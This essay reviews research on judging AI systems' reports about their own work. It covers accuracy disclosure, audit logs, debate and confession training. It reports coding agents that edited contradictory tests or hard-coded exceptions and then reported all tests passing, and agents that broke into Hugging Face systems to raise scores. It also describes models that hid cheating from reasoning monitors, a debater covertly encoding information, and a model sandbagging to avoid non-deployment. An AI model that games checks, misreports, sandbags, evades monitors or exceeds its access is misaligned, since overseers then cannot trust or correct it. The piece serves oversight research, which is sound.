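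Two features of the game made learning easier than it would be at work. Selectors saw what rejected candidates would have returned, while an evaluator who avoids an AI system learns nothing about it. The bots also all ran on the same model, and their returns varied much less than people's. The label "AI" would be far less informative if it covered both a model that usually tells the truth about its work and one that usually doesn't. An evaluator would then need to know which model wrote each report, and probably for what kind of task.

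### Knowing how often an AI is right

A published accuracy figure could spare people from learning by trial and error. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with 545 Americans who read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five episodes, then saw an AI's guess for each and could switch to it. They could win $3 for a correct final answer.

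The guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right about 56% of the time across 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose transcripts so that the AI would be right in one, two or three of the five. They told half of the participants how accurate it was. In the table, the figures for first guesses are approximate, calculated from the final accuracy and the reported change:

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it? | Switched to the AI's answer | First guesses correct | Final answers correct |
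|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. The least accurate version was right only 20% of the time, so they overestimated it by about 40 percentage points, and following its advice lowered their own accuracy by five points. Participants who knew its accuracy switched answers less often and avoided this loss.

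Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure restored people's own level of accuracy. This is true relative to each group's first guesses, but the groups' final accuracy was almost the same, at 25% and 26%. The informed group's first guesses, made before it learned anything about the AI, were less accurate than the other group's, though not significantly. The result for the 40% adviser is stronger because people who knew its accuracy finished with significantly more correct answers than those who did not.

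Telling people how accurate the best adviser was did not lead them to make full use of it. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had always followed it, but even those who knew this were right only 46% of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, although only 37% of those guesses were right, so the adviser's record did not look better than their own. Knowing an AI's true accuracy can correct over-trust but leave under-trust in place if people overestimate themselves. An evaluator might rely on an automated check more sensibly if she also knew how often she was right without it.

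The same approach could work for self-reports. A developer could publish how often a model's claims to have finished a task are true, and Anthropic's system cards already include scores for false completion claims. But the participants learned how accurate the AI was on the five transcripts in front of them, whereas a published score describes other tasks, where the model may behave differently.

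### Checking the record

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no program could follow the specification and pass every test. In one task, for example, the program had to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

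An agent could therefore truthfully report that "all five tests pass" without revealing that it had edited the faulty test or written a special exception for it. Ozer and Nti detected cheating by checking whether the agent had changed the test file and by running its program against the original tests. A program that passed all the original tests had to contain an exception, because a correct program would fail the faulty test.

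Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its 120 runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of the runs in which they cheated. An evaluator would not have predicted the cheating from their stated intentions either. When Ozer and Nti presented seven models with workplace dilemmas, the models chose the shortcut in only 1 of the 700 answers they gave as themselves. GPT-5.6 never chose it, even when told to imagine human impulses.

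With a record, an evaluator can check whether the agent read every file instead of judging whether "I read every file" sounds sincere. Two evaluators who disagree about the tone of a report can also use the record to settle the matter. But an evaluator still has to decide what to look up, and the palindrome task shows that checking only the agent's own claims is not enough. She also needs to ask what else would be true if the work were sound.

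Records are much less informative about motive. After the main experiment, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it. No model cheated in the 280 further runs, which included the five original models and two others. Many of the models may therefore have cheated because they took passing the tests to be the real goal, rather than because they were set on deceiving anyone. Changing the instructions provided evidence about motive that the test results alone could not, since a program with an exception for the faulty test looks the same whatever led the model to write it.

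This explanation does not excuse the reports. The three models' written reasoning identified the conflict in 95% of cases, so when a report omitted the conflict, the model had usually noticed it. An evaluator who could read the reasoning would have learned far more than from the final report alone. However, models also write the reasoning, and Ozer and Nti cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

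Investigators of real incidents have the same difficulty establishing motive. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ozer and Nti, citing OpenAI, write that the agents were looking for ways to improve their scores. Investigators can confirm a break-in from access records, but to determine what the agents were trying to do, they need other evidence, such as the agents' messages or reasoning, and some of that is again text the agents produced.

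Warning agents that their work will be checked may not be enough to stop them from cheating. In half of the main runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The warning's effect on cheating was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The clearer instruction worked far better than the warning, but Ozer and Nti added it later and did not compare the two in one preregistered experiment.

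Evaluators also have to open the records. *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment with 208 people, let participants read the two documents behind each of the AI's verdicts without leaving the page. Participants rated these documents as the most useful source, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, and people who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations. The evaluators most likely to over-trust an agent may therefore be the least likely to look at its log. When an earlier study offered sources as links, participants opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. Putting the relevant log entries beside each claim might encourage more checking than linking to the whole log, though neither experiment tested this with an agent's report on its own work.

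### Comparing answers and hearing both sides

When no record exists, an evaluator could ask the model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people one answer from GPT-4 and, separately, ten answers to the same question. Seeing ten answers did not significantly change people's trust in the model or how human-like they found it, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

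Some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One participant, who saw varied answers to one question, took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. Agreement can mislead participants because one model may repeat the same mistake. On another question, a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother, eight of ten answers in one set began by naming the woman who was the oldest child in her family and so could not have one. Agreement is an even poorer guide for a claim such as "I am honest", which a model may have learned to make every time.

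In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person or a weaker system judges between them. Debate is meant to make false claims easier to spot by giving each system a reason to expose the other's. If one system claims that the billing review covered every file, its opponent can name a file that it thinks the agent never opened, so the evaluator has to check one log entry instead of a hundred.

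The experiment in which Recchia and colleagues showed people AI-written arguments for both answers gives this idea only limited support. Participants then questioned a single chatbot instead of watching two opponents challenge each other, so the experiment was not a full test of debate.

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have unwanted effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which one debater works through a long calculation and states a probability at each step. An opponent can challenge any step, and the judge checks only the step in dispute. The judge's check is an estimate, so it has to tolerate small errors.

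Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this tolerance to pursue a second aim and still win. It can shift its estimates slightly, in a pattern that carries information about a question the judge was never asked to decide. The information per step grows with the square of the shift, so a debater that halves its shifts can convey the same amount over four times as many steps. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small errors that persist over several steps, which leaves less room for this but gives the judge more work.

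This result is theoretical, involves no human judges, and measures what the transcript reveals rather than whether anyone comes to believe something false. Still, the distinction applies to ordinary reports. An agent could truthfully list every file it read, but describe the files without faults at length and the faulty ones in a single line at the end. An evaluator who confirmed the list would be right to believe it, but confirming it would give her no reason to accept the report's impression that the code was safe.

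### Training models to confess

The remedies so far help evaluators judge a system's report, but a developer can also try to make the report more trustworthy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.

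During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep whatever reward it got by cheating and get more by admitting it. In ordinary training, admitting the cheating in the answer could lower the model's score.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty should be the easiest way to earn the second reward. A model that has cheated can point to the line where it did so, which is easy to verify, while a convincing denial may take more work. In the paper's example, a false denial fools the judge 50% of the time, so confessing earns more reward on average if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. The argument depends on the judge, because training would favour denial if the judge believed 90%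 of false denials but accepted only 85% of honest confessions.

OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, even when the count was wrong. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting faulty answers. But the model's confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

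Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so an evaluator also needs to know how often it misbehaved to judge its candour. The model would have concealed or missed about 9% of its misbehaviour if it had misbehaved in half of the cases, but 44% if it had misbehaved in only a tenth.

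According to OpenAI, most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Honesty training can do little about a mistake the model has not noticed. For example, an agent that wrongly believed it had opened all 100 files could sincerely report that it had done so.

In later results from Barak and colleagues, training made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour in most tests, but apparently less likely in a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit, a motive that a log would not show either.

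Barak and colleagues gave an automated monitor a model's confession, its step-by-step reasoning, or both. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession helped. Many of the tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, not whether the model had done something wrong, so they were poorly suited to confessions. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might confess honestly to what the evaluator asks about but not to problems the evaluator has not thought of.

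It is also unclear how much self-knowledge a confession contains. The confessing model, unlike an outside reviewer, can use the internal processing that produced its answer. But a different model might write an equally good report from the transcript alone. Barak and colleagues say they hope to compare confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's. This comparison would serve the same purpose as asking models about AI agents in general. If it showed no difference, a developer could use an independent reviewer instead.

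Other groups have trained self-reports differently. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals. The paper notes that such training changes the parts of the model that do its ordinary work, so it could make that work worse. The paper's own method puts an honest reviewer into a small add-on that is inactive while the main model answers, so developers can make the reviewer as cautious as they like without changing those answers.

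Models can also confess to things that are not true of them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models with deliberately implanted quirks and a control model that had none. The control model still confessed, in specific and sinister-sounding terms, to maximising engagement and data collection, and the details depended largely on the question. The rate at which the models with quirks confessed also varied greatly with the wording. None of these models had gone through OpenAI's confession training, so the example does not show how often that method produces false confessions. But an auditor who asked one leading question could easily have wrongly accused the control model.

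Evaluators may find a model's confessions especially persuasive, because a person who admits wrongdoing usually has something to lose. OpenAI's method deliberately removes that risk for the model, so being unflattering doesn't make a confession more believable. Evaluators can rely on a confession to the extent that the model's earlier confessions were accurate on similar tasks, or that it includes details they can check, such as the name of a file the model didn't open.
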